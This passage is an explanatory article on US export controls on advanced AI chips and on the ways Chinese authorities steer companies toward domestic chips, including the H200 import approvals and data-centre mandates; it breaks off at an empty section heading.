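# Chinese state subsidies and state direction of AI chip purchases under US export controls

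## AI chips, US export controls and the Chinese buyers

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to supply China with the most powerful AI chips and with many of the machines that make them. These rules are export controls, though people commonly call them sanctions. The difference matters a little because the US government can grant licences and sometimes has. In November 2026 it extended the controls to chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries.

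In response to the US export controls, Chinese officials steer which chips Chinese companies buy through written orders, private pressure and the power to hold foreign chips at the border. The state also funds domestic AI chips, meaning those designed by Chinese companies such as Huawei, and subsidizes the cost of using them. Whether this money can replace what the controls withhold depends on technical facts about chips and on exactly which chips the rules cover.

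### What an AI chip does

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and almost all the work of building or running one is multiplying tables of numbers. An ordinary processor handles a few instructions at a time. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first built for graphics and games, performs the same instruction on thousands of numbers at once, which suits this multiplication well. Nvidia, the US company that dominates the market, added special units for such multiplication in 2017. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which multiplied two four-by-four tables and added a third, performing 64 multiply-and-add steps per tick of the chip's clock.

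Later units process bigger tables and shorter numbers. A 16-bit number takes up half the memory of a 32-bit one and needs less silicon to multiply, and the newest chips can use numbers as short as 4 bits. A claim about a chip's speed therefore means little without knowing the length of the numbers. US regulators also had to solve this problem when they wrote the export rules.

To train a model, a developer runs text through it, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Training a leading model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. The chips must keep exchanging results, so slow links between them leave much of their computing capacity idle.

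Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. One answer takes little computing, and although a service with millions of users needs a great deal, the work divides easily among machines with no fast connection between them. Memory speed is often the bottleneck, because the chip has to fetch the model's weights again for each word it produces, and its arithmetic units sit idle until the weights arrive. A chip with fast memory but modest arithmetic speed can therefore be decent for inference even if it is a poor choice for training.

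High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data through a very wide connection. HBM has improved more slowly than processors have. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that in Nvidia's data-centre chips, 16-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth each took more than three years to double. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States have long made nearly all HBM, and the US government has restricted its sale to China since December 2024.

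Nvidia designs its chips but owns no factory to make them. Its best chips are made by TSMC of Taiwan, a foundry, which is a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. Foundries name each generation of their manufacturing process, or process node, by a length such as 7 or 4 nanometres. The length no longer measures any particular part of the chip, but a lower figure still means more transistors in the same area and less electricity per operation. A foundry prints many chips on one silicon wafer, and the share that work is called the yield. Yield tends to fall as chips get larger, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. AI chips are about as large as the printing equipment allows. In 2024 Nvidia began joining two pieces of silicon, called dies, into one product, which allows a larger product than a single die and also helps the yield. A packaging company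 may then mount the dies and the HBM together.

Software also makes it harder to switch away from Nvidia. Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a framework with nearly two decades of ready-made libraries, and much AI code is written for it. A company that moves to a Huawei chip has to port its code, find what now runs slowly and rewrite that part, at a cost not included in the chip's price.

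### From listed companies to listed chips

The US began tightening its controls on advanced semiconductors in 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, but for the first few years it mostly restricted particular firms. One way it does this is the Entity List, which names companies and other organisations that cannot be supplied with goods covered by US export rules unless the US government grants a licence. Huawei has been on the list since 2019. The controls on AI chips depend instead on the chip and its destination, so supplying them to a Chinese firm requires a licence even if the firm is not on the list.

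The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export rules, introduced the product-based controls on 7 October 2022. They stopped Nvidia and its US rival AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China without a licence. *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, called the step "a genuine landmark".

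The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore kept the arithmetic speed and slowed the links to make the A800 and H800, which went on sale legally in China. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, officials underestimated how far a developer could get with large quantities of weaker chips and relied too heavily on link speed, which a manufacturer could understate or leave adjustable after the sale. DeepSeek, the Chinese start-up whose models drew worldwide attention in early 2025, built its V3 and R1 models on H800s (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, 2026). The limits on manufacturing, which aimed to hold Chinese foundries at about 14 to 16 nanometres, also fell short at first. In September 2023 Huawei was selling a phone with a 7-nanometre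 processor from SMIC, mainland China's leading foundry.

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed a gap in its export controls with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS stopped testing chips by link speed and instead judged them by their computing power and their computing power per unit of silicon area. The new rule barred exports of two Nvidia chips to China, as Tom's Hardware reported in *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China*. By then, according to the think tank IFP, Chinese firms had been able to buy the H800 for nearly seven months.

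The export rules measure computing power by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip of the 2023 boom, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800 (989 × 16). It runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so its TPP stays the same, and a manufacturer cannot change the chip's score by quoting a different number length. The 2023 rule required a licence to export chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more to China, and set lower limits for chips with a lot of computing power for their silicon area.

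In the same round, BIS added two Chinese chip designers, Biren and Moore Threads, and their subsidiaries to the Entity List, 13 entities in all. As Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* notes, a foundry now needed a BIS licence to send these companies the chips it had made for them. Such a listing keeps a Chinese designer from having its own products made at TSMC, while the chip controls keep Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best products.

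Nvidia redesigned its chips again and produced the H20, which has a TPP of about 2,400, less than a sixth of the H100's, but plenty of fast memory, so it suits inference much better than training. BIS continued to close other routes. In December 2024 it restricted HBM and, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, added 140 entities, most of them Chinese, to the Entity List. US officials had also learned that Huawei had used shell companies to obtain advanced dies from TSMC, more than two million of them according to IFP. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* required foundries and packagers to check whose chips they were really making.

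### The reversals of 2025 and the H200

Each rule so far had been stricter than the last, and in April 2025 the Trump administration tightened the controls again by requiring a licence for the H20. Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge for stock it could not sell. In July the administration told Nvidia that it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. The administration also abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden presidency, before enforcement began.

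President Trump made a larger concession on 8 December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, and AMD its MI325X, for a fee of 25% to the US government. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. BIS put the policy into a rule in January 2026. It had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for such chips. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it would now review each application on its merits if the chip was below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The H200 is well below both limits, but Nvidia's next generation exceeds the TPP limit, with the B200 at around 36,000.

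The licence conditions capped shipments of a product to China at half of what the maker shipped to customers in the United States, required the buyer to screen out unauthorised remote users, and required third-party testing of each shipment on US soil. The text in the Federal Register (2026) also kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese-headquartered firms outside China, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Beijing than in Malaysia.

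Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the change cut the performance gap between the best chip available without restriction and the best chip a controlled country could get from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. This estimate compares individual chips and assumes that they are delivered. A BIS licence gives only US approval, however, and Chinese authorities turned away chips that the US government had licensed.

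### The rule of November 2026

Chinese firms could also use Nvidia chips without buying them, by renting time on them in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and connecting from Beijing. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the legal basis to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that selling computing capacity over a network is not an export. BIS confirmed that view in 2014. The customer receives only results, with no hardware or controlled software. Early in 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* described remote access as "a path of least resistance" for those whom the chip controls shut out. Quartz (2026) reported that in May BIS reminded exporters that a Chinese-headquartered company needs a licence to acquire advanced chips anywhere outside the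 United States, including through a foreign subsidiary. The reminder concerned ownership, so Chinese companies could still rent chips from other owners.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) largely closed it. BIS made the text public on 16 November and it took effect on 19 November. It is an "interim final rule", which means that it binds at once while the public still has 60 days to comment. By BIS's own account in Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work. (Under a recent executive order the document writes "super intelligence" wherever earlier rules had "artificial intelligence".)

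The central provision still formally regulates the chip rather than the act of renting it. Anyone who exports or passes on an advanced AI chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant" volume of computing to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This applies wherever the data centre is located, and if a cloud reseller trains models for a Chinese client, that counts as access by the client. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an operator who bought chips for permitted customers, and later uses them to serve Chinese customers above the limit, needs a licence for the change of use. BIS will decide applications case by case.

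"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total across the chips. That is about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each, or about 5,000 of the much weaker H20. TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* rounds the H100 figure to 750 and gives the equivalent as around 330 B200s. DeepSeek reported training V3, which dates from the end of 2024, in a little under two months on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100. A site just below the threshold would need about five months for the same run. The limit therefore leaves Chinese firms room for research and a modest inference service, but they would need a licence for anything like a current frontier training run.

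A firm might try to stay under the threshold by renting 700 chips in each of ten places. BIS partly addressed this by also applying the threshold to "linked data centres", sites that share resources and balance work between them as one system. Sites without such links appear to count separately, though Morrison Foerster treats both the threshold and the method of adding up chips as matters for the industry to raise in its comments. Even if unlinked sites do count separately, chips scattered across them suit inference far better than training because of the link speeds discussed above.

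The only exemption based on purpose is for commercial recommender systems, which pick the next video or product to show a user. This matters to ByteDance and Alibaba, whose core businesses run on such systems. The exemption does not cover anything that generates text, images, video or code.

The rule also requires a licence for all advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Chinese-headquartered buyers in those countries already needed a licence. The change extends the requirement to other buyers, such as a local cloud company with no visible Chinese owner, but exempts US-headquartered companies if the exporter reports the transaction. Those US companies still come under the data-centre provision when they rent to Chinese clients. A recent case had contributed to the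 worry about diversion. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that a company called Megaspeed made deals for $12 billion of Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China.

The rules have also changed for chips that Chinese-owned firms design and have made abroad. Under the January 2025 rule, BIS presumes that any advanced logic chip leaving a foundry is a controlled AI chip unless the foundry or packager overcomes that presumption. An earlier notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists three ways to do so: through a designer that BIS has approved, a designer that counts as authorised because it meets set criteria, or an approved packaging company. The November rule narrows these options when the designer or its ultimate parent is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips. For example, a Singapore design house with a parent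 in Shenzhen can no longer rely on a packager's assurance to overcome the presumption.

A data centre that was already supplying Chinese-headquartered customers above the threshold has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or it will "face future export restrictions". Those restrictions would affect the operator's next delivery of chips. That is probably enough to pressure an operator that plans to keep growing, but it is not an order to stop existing rentals. BIS also makes statements in the rule about the legal status of earlier rentals. Morrison Foerster calls these statements contestable, and Wiley Rein reads the earlier rules as not barring such services at all.

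### The buyers and the agencies

Four kinds of customer make up most of the Chinese market for AI chips. The large internet groups, chiefly Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, train their own models, serve hundreds of millions of users and rent out computing to others. Alibaba and Baidu also design AI chips, so they compete with some of their suppliers. The AI start-ups, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot (the maker of the Kimi models) and Z.ai, are much smaller, and their survival depends on the quality of their models, so slow or unfamiliar hardware is especially harmful to them. The three big telecoms operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, are state-owned and run large cloud businesses. The last group is the rest of the state sector, which consists of ministries, other state-owned enterprises, public laboratories and the computing centres that local governments have built.

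The government's hold over these buyers differs a good deal. It appoints the heads of the telecoms operators, while ByteDance is a private company with large revenues abroad. Three agencies do most of the steering:

- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the central planning agency, with a say over large investment projects and energy policy.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees the electronics industry and regulates the telecoms operators.
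- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and can call companies in over data and network security.

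## How the Chinese state directs purchases of AI chips

State direction is any act, other than a subsidy, by which Chinese authorities change which AI chips a buyer chooses. An official who tells a company to cancel its Nvidia order is directing its purchases, even if the official puts nothing in writing. Cheap electricity that a city offers the company for running Huawei chips counts as a subsidy instead.

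The Chinese state directs purchases of AI chips in four ways. It issues written mandates, which are formal orders or lists that bind a defined group of buyers. It also gives informal guidance through unpublished instructions or pressure, which officials often deliver in meetings. Through entry approval, it lets foreign chips into the mainland or holds them at the border. Finally, it plans quotas, which are shares of domestic technology that it intends to require in future programmes.

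| Form | Who issues it | Whom it binds | How officials enforce it | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written mandate | Central government; reports often do not name the agency | State-owned data-centre companies, projects with state funding, government purchasers | They suspend projects, cancel orders and make owners remove installed chips | Mostly unnamed sources |
| Informal guidance | The CAC and other authorities | The companies that officials contact, mainly large internet groups | No stated penalty, but the CAC also regulates these companies' main business | Mostly unnamed sources |
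| Entry approval | The NDRC, case by case | Companies that want to bring H200s into the mainland | The chips stay outside | Unnamed sources for the conditions; US testimony and Nvidia's sales figures for the effect |
| Planned quota | The NDRC and other agencies, in a draft | Mainly the state telecoms operators | Nothing to enforce yet | Unnamed sources for the quota; official statements for the network it would cover |

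Most of what outsiders know about these measures comes from journalists citing unnamed sources, and the ministries usually do not answer questions about them. The reports are fairly consistent, but many repeat the same story from Reuters, Bloomberg, the Financial Times or The Information, so a dozen articles may depend on the same two sources.

### Mandates for data centres with state money

In August 2025 the government required publicly owned data-centre companies to buy at least half of their chips from Chinese producers, according to CRN Asia's *Does Beijing’s Nvidia ban signal a new phase in US-China tech standoff?*. Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (2026) describes the rule as applying to data centres in general, which would also bind ByteDance and Alibaba. CRN Asia's narrower description is safer, because officials continued to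 deal with those two companies separately, one chip model at a time.

A stricter order in November 2025 required data-centre projects with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips, according to a Reuters report based on two sources and relayed by Goreja in *China bans foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres amid US tensions*. Owners of projects less than 30% complete had to remove all foreign chips and drop any plans to buy more. Officials would decide case by case about projects at an advanced stage.

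Suppose two local computing centres each planned to install 1,000 Nvidia chips with the help of a provincial grant. The one that is 20% complete has to start again with chips from Huawei or another Chinese designer. The one that is 80% complete may get to keep its Nvidia chips, but its owner must wait for officials to decide. It is unclear whether "complete" refers to building work, money spent or chips installed, and the definition would affect the outcome for a centre with finished halls but empty racks. Some projects stopped before construction began, including one in a northwestern province that had planned to use Nvidia chips.

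The order probably covers more data centres than "state-funded" suggests. According to Reuters, most Chinese data centres received state support for construction, and AI data-centre projects have attracted more than $100 billion in government funding since 2021. The order would therefore seem to cover a private operator that received a single local grant, but not a company that paid for its whole site. Because the operator accepted the grant before learning of the condition and receives nothing extra for complying, the order counts as state direction, although past subsidies determine who must follow it.

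Government offices and many state enterprises choose from lists of approved products. The lists are part of Xinchuang (short for "information technology application innovation" in Chinese), a programme to replace foreign hardware and software in the state sector. In December 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people, that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) had added AI processors from the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon to an official procurement list for the first time.

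In May 2026, nine types of domestic AI chip, including products from Huawei, Alibaba, Biren and Moore Threads, passed a review by a Chinese technology-security agency, according to Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*. This opened the way to wider use in sectors with stricter security requirements. Passing the review makes a chip eligible but does not require anyone to buy it. An approved list amounts to a mandate only if buyers may not go outside it, and it is unclear how strictly state buyers must keep to the list when buying AI chips.

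### Requests to the internet companies

The large internet companies can pay for data centres themselves, so rules for state-funded sites do not cover all their purchases. Officials have mostly dealt with these companies in private.

In the summer of 2025, just as Washington was allowing sales of Nvidia's H20 again, Chinese authorities summoned the company's representatives over suspected security vulnerabilities in the chip. They then urged domestic technology companies to halt their orders, Goreja recounts. The government said it was worried about a backdoor, a hidden way for an outsider to gain access to the chip. At this stage officials were discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips but had not forbidden them.

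In September the CAC went further with the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the US limits. It told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop buying the chip and end all testing immediately, according to a Financial Times report summarised by CRN Asia. Several companies had planned to order tens of thousands and had begun trials with Nvidia's server suppliers. The halt to testing probably had its own effect, because a company that has never tried a chip in its own servers cannot quickly switch to it if the policy loosens. A Chinese technology executive told the Financial Times that people had earlier hoped Nvidia supplies would resume if relations improved, but that it was now "all hands on deck to build the domestic system".

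This order is hard to classify, but it fits better under informal guidance than under mandates. The CAC delivered it privately to particular firms, it covered a single product, and there is no known text that other companies could consult. Like a mandate, though, it left the companies no choice. The CAC regulates the apps and data their businesses depend on, so they have good reason to comply with even informal guidance that mentions no penalty.

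Officials used the same method on the H200. In early January 2026, about a month after President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the chip to China, they asked some Chinese technology companies to halt their orders. According to RTÉ's *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders*, which carries a Reuters summary of a report in The Information, the government wanted to keep companies from stockpiling the chip while it decided whether to admit it, and on what conditions. Beijing was also expected to require companies to buy domestic AI chips, according to the report. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington neither confirmed nor denied the request, but spoke of basing national development on the country's "own strengths" and of remaining open to cooperation.

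Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that month that the company did not expect a formal announcement from Beijing and was treating purchase orders as the signal of approval. Tracking orders is a reasonable way for outsiders to follow informal guidance, but it works badly when officials are asking buyers to hold their orders for now.

### The H200 at the border

The state then began requiring NDRC approval for every H200 purchase, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Entry approval is easier to enforce than guidance, because a company can quietly ignore a request but needs smugglers or other indirect routes to get chips that officials have not let in.

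For about half a year, almost no Nvidia H200 chips reached China. By May 2026 Washington had licensed roughly ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. That month Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said the company had not yet earned any revenue from the H200 in China and did not know whether China would allow any imports of the chip.

In July Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they would be able to buy some Nvidia H200 chips. *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a company has to state how many chips it needs and why. It also has to explain why a domestic chip would not do, according to *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026), which cites one source of its own in addition to The Information's two. Officials wanted the companies to use the H200 for training and to give priority to Chinese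 processors for inference. The total was undecided but might be fewer than 200,000 chips, which *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) puts at less than half of what the companies had requested. For comparison, a single large data centre can hold more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads the BIS, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that there had been "very few" shipments under the licences and called the quantity "trivial". His remarks covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

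Larger deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reports that US licences allowed each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but that Chinese regulators wanted most of that allowance to stay off the mainland and were steering buyers to Hong Kong, which does not have the electricity to run the chips. Hong Kong is a separate customs territory, so chips can arrive there without entering the mainland market.

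About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November, according to two unnamed people quoted by Reuters in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). One source said several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips in recent months. Three sources said small quantities had also reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports.

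Nvidia's accounts give a partial check on these numbers. Kress, by then interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If that revenue had covered all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, each would have cost $4,000, far too little for an H200. Either Nvidia had not booked most of those chips as sold in that quarter, or the estimate of 600,000 is too high. The first explanation is plausible because the Financial Times had reported in August that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers. The sales figure is consistent with the small deliveries. At a rough guess of $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, enough to give eight companies 10,000 each.

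Prices on the unofficial market also suggest that the border controls matter. By the end of October, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one of Reuters' sources. Washington still barred the chip a year earlier, and its later decision to license the H200 should have lowered the price if Beijing had let the chips in freely. Growing demand for computing also explains some of the increase, so it is unclear from the price how much Beijing's restrictions added.

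Kress also announced on 17 November that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to resume. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), she did not say why, or whether the halt would be permanent. Beijing's restrictions may have contributed, since hundreds of thousands of chips were already waiting and Nvidia had little reason to send more. But the BIS had published its rule on overseas rental only the day before, and Nvidia was under political pressure at home over its dealings with China, so the halt is weaker evidence about Chinese policy than the stockpile is.

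### The draft plan for 80% domestic technology

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on data centres across the country. State firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of them and link them into one network by 2028. Huawei and other local suppliers would provide at least 80% of technology such as AI chips. Bloomberg's sources said the discussions were at an early stage and details could change.

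Other coverage soon dropped this caution. In July, Gao (2026) wrote in *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia’s advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers* that China "is allocating" the money and that domestic companies "will" supply at least 80% of core technologies. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) objects that even the sum was not new. In January 2025, when three government bodies issued guidelines for national data infrastructure, officials had projected about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years. The objection is fair about the money, but it does not address the 80% quota, the part of the plan that would direct purchases.

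The government has adopted the network in the plan, though not necessarily the whole plan. In April 2026 the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership body, called for six infrastructure networks, one of them for computing. In June an NDRC spokesperson, Li Chao, said that market forces would play the decisive role in building the computing network, according to 刘 (2026), *全国一体化算力网加快建设*, in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. In August the NDRC was still preparing a special plan or implementation programme for each of the six, according to 祝 (2026), *“六张网”建设加快推进，多地明确编制出台实施方案*, in the business news outlet Yicai. Around the start of September the State Council, China's cabinet, held a meeting that again took up computing infrastructure. 经济参考报's *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (2026), in the state-run Economic Information Daily, reports that the State Council called for research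 on key technologies and equipment, and for their use.

None of these three accounts mentions a required share of domestic chips, so the 80% quota is still a reported draft, with no official confirmation that the government has adopted it. It might exist in an unpublished document, as other Chinese rules on chips apparently do. 人民日报's *超六成算力纳入监测，一体化算力网如何建？* (2026), an article in the party newspaper People's Daily, quotes an official at a research centre under the NDRC who expects 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in the computing network by 2030. This is twice Bloomberg's figure and may well count different things, so it does not settle whether the quota was adopted.

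The draft quota also seems hard to reconcile with the order of November 2025. If projects with state funding may use no foreign AI chips, an 80% rule for a largely state-funded network would be a relaxation. The 80% may refer to all the technology in a data centre, including servers and network equipment, while the ban on foreign AI chips continues, or officials may have found that they cannot apply the ban everywhere. Bloomberg's wording is consistent with either explanation.

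The quota's effects would depend heavily on how officials measured it. A data centre with 1,000 AI chips, 800 of them domestic, would meet an 80% quota by number of chips. But if each domestic chip had a third of the computing power of a foreign one, the domestic chips would supply only 57% of the data centre's computing power. If officials instead measured spending on all equipment, Chinese-made servers and cables could fill part of the quota and leave more room for foreign chips.

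At least one flagship site has gone beyond 80% without any published quota. The main node of the national supercomputing network, in Zhengzhou, had 60,000 domestic AI chips running in August, and in September People's Daily described a cluster of 100,000 chips there, all domestic. Because the site is a state-run showpiece, it is a poor guide to what ordinary provincial data centres will buy, but it shows that the authorities can fill a large site without Nvidia chips.

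### Why Beijing holds back chips that its companies want

Chinese companies have asked for far more H200s than their government has let in. Three explanations are common, and some have stronger evidence than others.

The best-supported explanation is that Beijing wants to build up its own chip industry. A Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times attributes the delays partly to a fear that an influx of American-designed processors would hinder this long-held goal. A company that buys Nvidia chips gives its money to a foreign supplier and keeps its programmers on Nvidia's CUDA software. If it buys from Huawei instead, its engineers find the faults and write the missing software, which makes it easier for the next buyer to switch.

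Officials' treatment of different chips fits this explanation. In 2025 Chinese regulators concluded that domestic processors matched or surpassed the weakened chips Nvidia was allowed to sell in China, and the CAC then told companies to stop buying one of those Nvidia chips. That conclusion would be hard to extend to the much stronger H200. In July 2026 officials made an exception for the H200 in training, where domestic chips are weakest, but continued to prefer Chinese processors for inference. Analysts quoted by Feng called this a "middle-ground solution" that relieves a bottleneck in training while domestic chipmakers catch up.

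A reasonable objection to this account is that Chinese chipmakers already have more customers than they can serve. SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, and DeepSeek and other buyers face waits of over a year for the latest chips, according to an analyst cited in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). Blocking the purchase of an H200 therefore does not lead to the sale of another Huawei chip this year, and the buyer may go without. The policy could still have an industrial motive if it is meant to assure chipmakers and their investors that customers will still be there when new factories open. But until then it leaves China with fewer AI chips, which may be why officials have started to make exceptions.

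Security is the reason officials give most openly. They said that the H20 might contain a backdoor, and Beijing has cited cybersecurity over the H200 too. A fear of spying would explain why the strictest rules apply to data centres that receive state money, but it explains the treatment of private companies less well. If officials believed that the H200 had a backdoor, they would have little reason to let Alibaba and DeepSeek train their most valuable models on it. Limiting the number of chips would also make little sense, since 10,000 compromised chips could leak a great deal.

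Concern about supply fits the evidence more easily. Washington stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025, allowed them again that summer, and then restricted overseas chip rental in November 2026. These changes could convince a Chinese planner that American chips are unreliable, even one who doesn't believe they contain backdoors. Tan Kong Yam, an economist quoted by Kok and colleagues, says that China "cannot depend on the goodwill of individual American corporate leaders". This concern leads to much the same policy as the industrial motive, so outsiders cannot easily tell the two apart.

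The remaining explanation is that Beijing is bargaining with Washington. By turning away H200s, it can suggest that the US licences are a minor concession and hold back an approval that it could later trade for something else. Hsiao (2026), in *What China's rumored limited reopening to Nvidia's H200 implies*, places the July exception in the context of a shifting balance between US export leverage and China's effort to depend less on foreign chips. The timing of other measures may also point to bargaining. In the same week that the RTX Pro 6000D order was reported, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken antitrust law over its 2020 purchase of the networking company Mellanox, though the investigation dated from December 2024. The ban for state-funded data centres was reported two days after Trump said that China could deal with Nvidia, though not for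 its most advanced chips.

The timing of China's measures is weak evidence that they are bargaining moves, because US and Chinese chip measures have been so frequent that almost any two fall close together. If bargaining were the main motive, Beijing would probably loosen its restrictions when Washington offered something. Washington made its largest offer, the H200 licences, in December 2025 and January 2026, and Chinese officials responded by asking companies to stop ordering the chips. When officials relented in July, The Information's sources attributed the change to demand for AI processors. Bargaining may influence when Beijing acts, but it is the least supported explanation for the policy as a whole.

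The agencies may also disagree with each other. Because their duties differ, the CAC would probably talk about backdoors and the MIIT would probably favour domestic chipmakers, while the NDRC also has to consider whether the country's AI companies have enough computing power. A policy that blocks the H200 for months, occasionally lets in 10,000, and leaves the rest in Hong Kong could be a clever compromise or the result of several agencies each having a say.

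### A firm that expects a ban

The definition of state direction is hard to apply to private companies that buy domestic chips before anyone tells them to. Suppose a software company is planning a data centre with its own money, and its engineers prefer Nvidia chips. No official has contacted the company and no rule applies to it, but its managers order from Huawei because they expect one to apply soon.

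The managers' reasoning can be sensible. Suppose Nvidia chips would save the company 20 million yuan if it could keep them, but it would lose 100 million if officials later made it remove them. With these made-up numbers, domestic chips are the better choice if the managers think the chance of forced removal is greater than one in six. Before November 2025 they might have thought that chance negligible. Then they read that the government had told other companies to remove chips from partly built data centres, and this changed what they bought even though the order did not apply to them.

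This should count as state direction, because the definition requires only that an act of the authorities changed the buyer's choice, even if the act was not addressed to that buyer. If the managers have only a vague sense that foreign chips are going out of favour, and cannot connect it with anything an official has done or said, their purchase should not count. Counting it would stretch the term to cover nearly every domestic chip sold in China. A purchase made for fear that Washington will cut off Nvidia's supplies or software updates should not count either, because that pressure comes from US policy.

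One test of whether the state directed a purchase is to ask what the company would have bought if the Chinese authorities had done nothing. The test is hard to apply because a company that wants to stay on good terms with the government will probably say that it chose domestic chips on their merits. Managers may not know the answer themselves when price, delivery times and politics all favor the same chips.

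In a Bloomberg Intelligence survey of 60 executives at Chinese software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies, reported by Gao, respondents planned to raise the domestic share of their spending on AI chips from 30% to 46% over the following year. Some of this increase must be due to state direction, as Beijing has urged companies not to use the H20. But the H20 was also becoming harder to find, and some buyers may have found a Chinese chip that was good enough for inference. The published results do not separate these reasons, so the 16-point increase is at most an upper limit on what state direction added to these companies' plans.

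## What Chinese companies buy, and why

Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million AI chips in China in 2025, more than all Chinese designers combined. In the first half of 2026 it shipped 678,000, only about 100,000 more than Huawei. By then Chinese officials had been telling buyers to avoid Nvidia, the US government had withheld Nvidia's better chips, and the Chinese alternatives had improved. Each could explain part of the fall. If pressure from Beijing was the main cause, Nvidia's sales would recover once Beijing relented, but buyers who switched because the Chinese chips suited them would probably keep buying them.

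### Market shares that seem to clash

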